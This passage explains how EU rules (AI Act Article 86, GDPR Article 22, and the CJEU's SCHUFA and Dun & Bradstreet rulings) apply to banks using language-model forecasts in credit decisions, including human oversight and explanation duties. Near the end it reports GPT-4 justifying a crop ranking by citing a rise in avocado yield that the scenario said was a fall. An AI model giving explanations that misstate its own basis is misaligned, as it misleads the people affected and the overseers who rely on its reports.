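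Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on them. To use this right, they must believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a person made the final decision, so the bank would need to know what its loan officer saw, changed and relied on.

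Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Chaturvedi and colleagues still give the earlier date, 2 August 2026.

| Rule | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Articles 12, 14 and 26, for listed uses such as credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
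| Articles 12, 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |

As the National Law Review notes, the first group also includes employment and education. Article 86 kept its original date, but its practical effect before December 2027 is unclear because it covers listed high-risk systems, and the Omnibus also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

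The European Union also kept an exemption for systems already in use. If a bank's pipeline is on the market before December 2027, the high-risk duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Replacing the language model could therefore trigger the duties, if that counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. For AI in regulated products, the European Commission can limit the logging and oversight duties where product law already gives equivalent protection.

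### When a forecast counts as a decision

Older rules apply to some forecasts about people. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company might expect to avoid this restriction if the model produces only a probability and a person makes the decision.

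The EU's Court of Justice limited that option in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, which calculates the probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA argued that only the lenders made decisions. The Court held that calculating the probability is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused a loan when the probability was too low.

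The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would escape the rules, and the lender usually couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. Under the ruling, such scoring is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can also demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

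The same reasoning would cover a language model's forecast that a farmer will default, if one company sells the forecast and a bank nearly always follows it, even if a loan officer signs the decision. The drought forecast falls outside these rules because it isn't personal data. The judgment applies less directly to a bank that runs the pipeline itself, but European data protection authorities have long advised that token human involvement doesn't take a decision outside Article 22.

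### What explanation is owed

A second case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), dealt with what people can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it has to give that information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

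The ruling fits fairly well with a pipeline that ends in code. Suppose a bank refuses loan applicants whose probability of default is above 0.10, and a farmer's is 0.12. The bank could tell the farmer that with €10,000 less debt, the probability would have been 0.08 and the bank would have approved the application.

With a language model, the bank has to make sure that the difference is real. In the diagnosis experiments, GPT-5's repeated answers about the same patient had a standard deviation of about 0.09. If the loan forecasts varied as much, a change from 0.12 to 0.08 between two single runs could easily be noise. The bank would need at least 40 runs at each level of debt to be reasonably confident that the debt had caused the change.

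The requirement to explain what was "actually applied" also makes it risky to have the model write the explanation. GPT-4 explained one of its crop rankings by citing a rise in avocado yield, although the scenario specified a fall. A bank that sent a customer an explanation like that would not be describing the procedure it had used.

### Agreement is not a legal test

None of these articles or judgments treats agreement between people and a model as a test of compliance. But the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and their providers to declare how they measured accuracy, so a provider could use an agreement rate as one measure. The delayed technical standards may be more specific.

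In a case like SCHUFA's, a high agreement rate could count against the bank. If loan officers follow the model's forecasts in 98% of cases, the forecasts may nearly always be right, but a court could also take the agreement as evidence that the bank draws strongly on them. To show that its officers exercise their own judgment, the bank could have them record a decision on some applications before they see the forecast, and keep both that decision and the final one.
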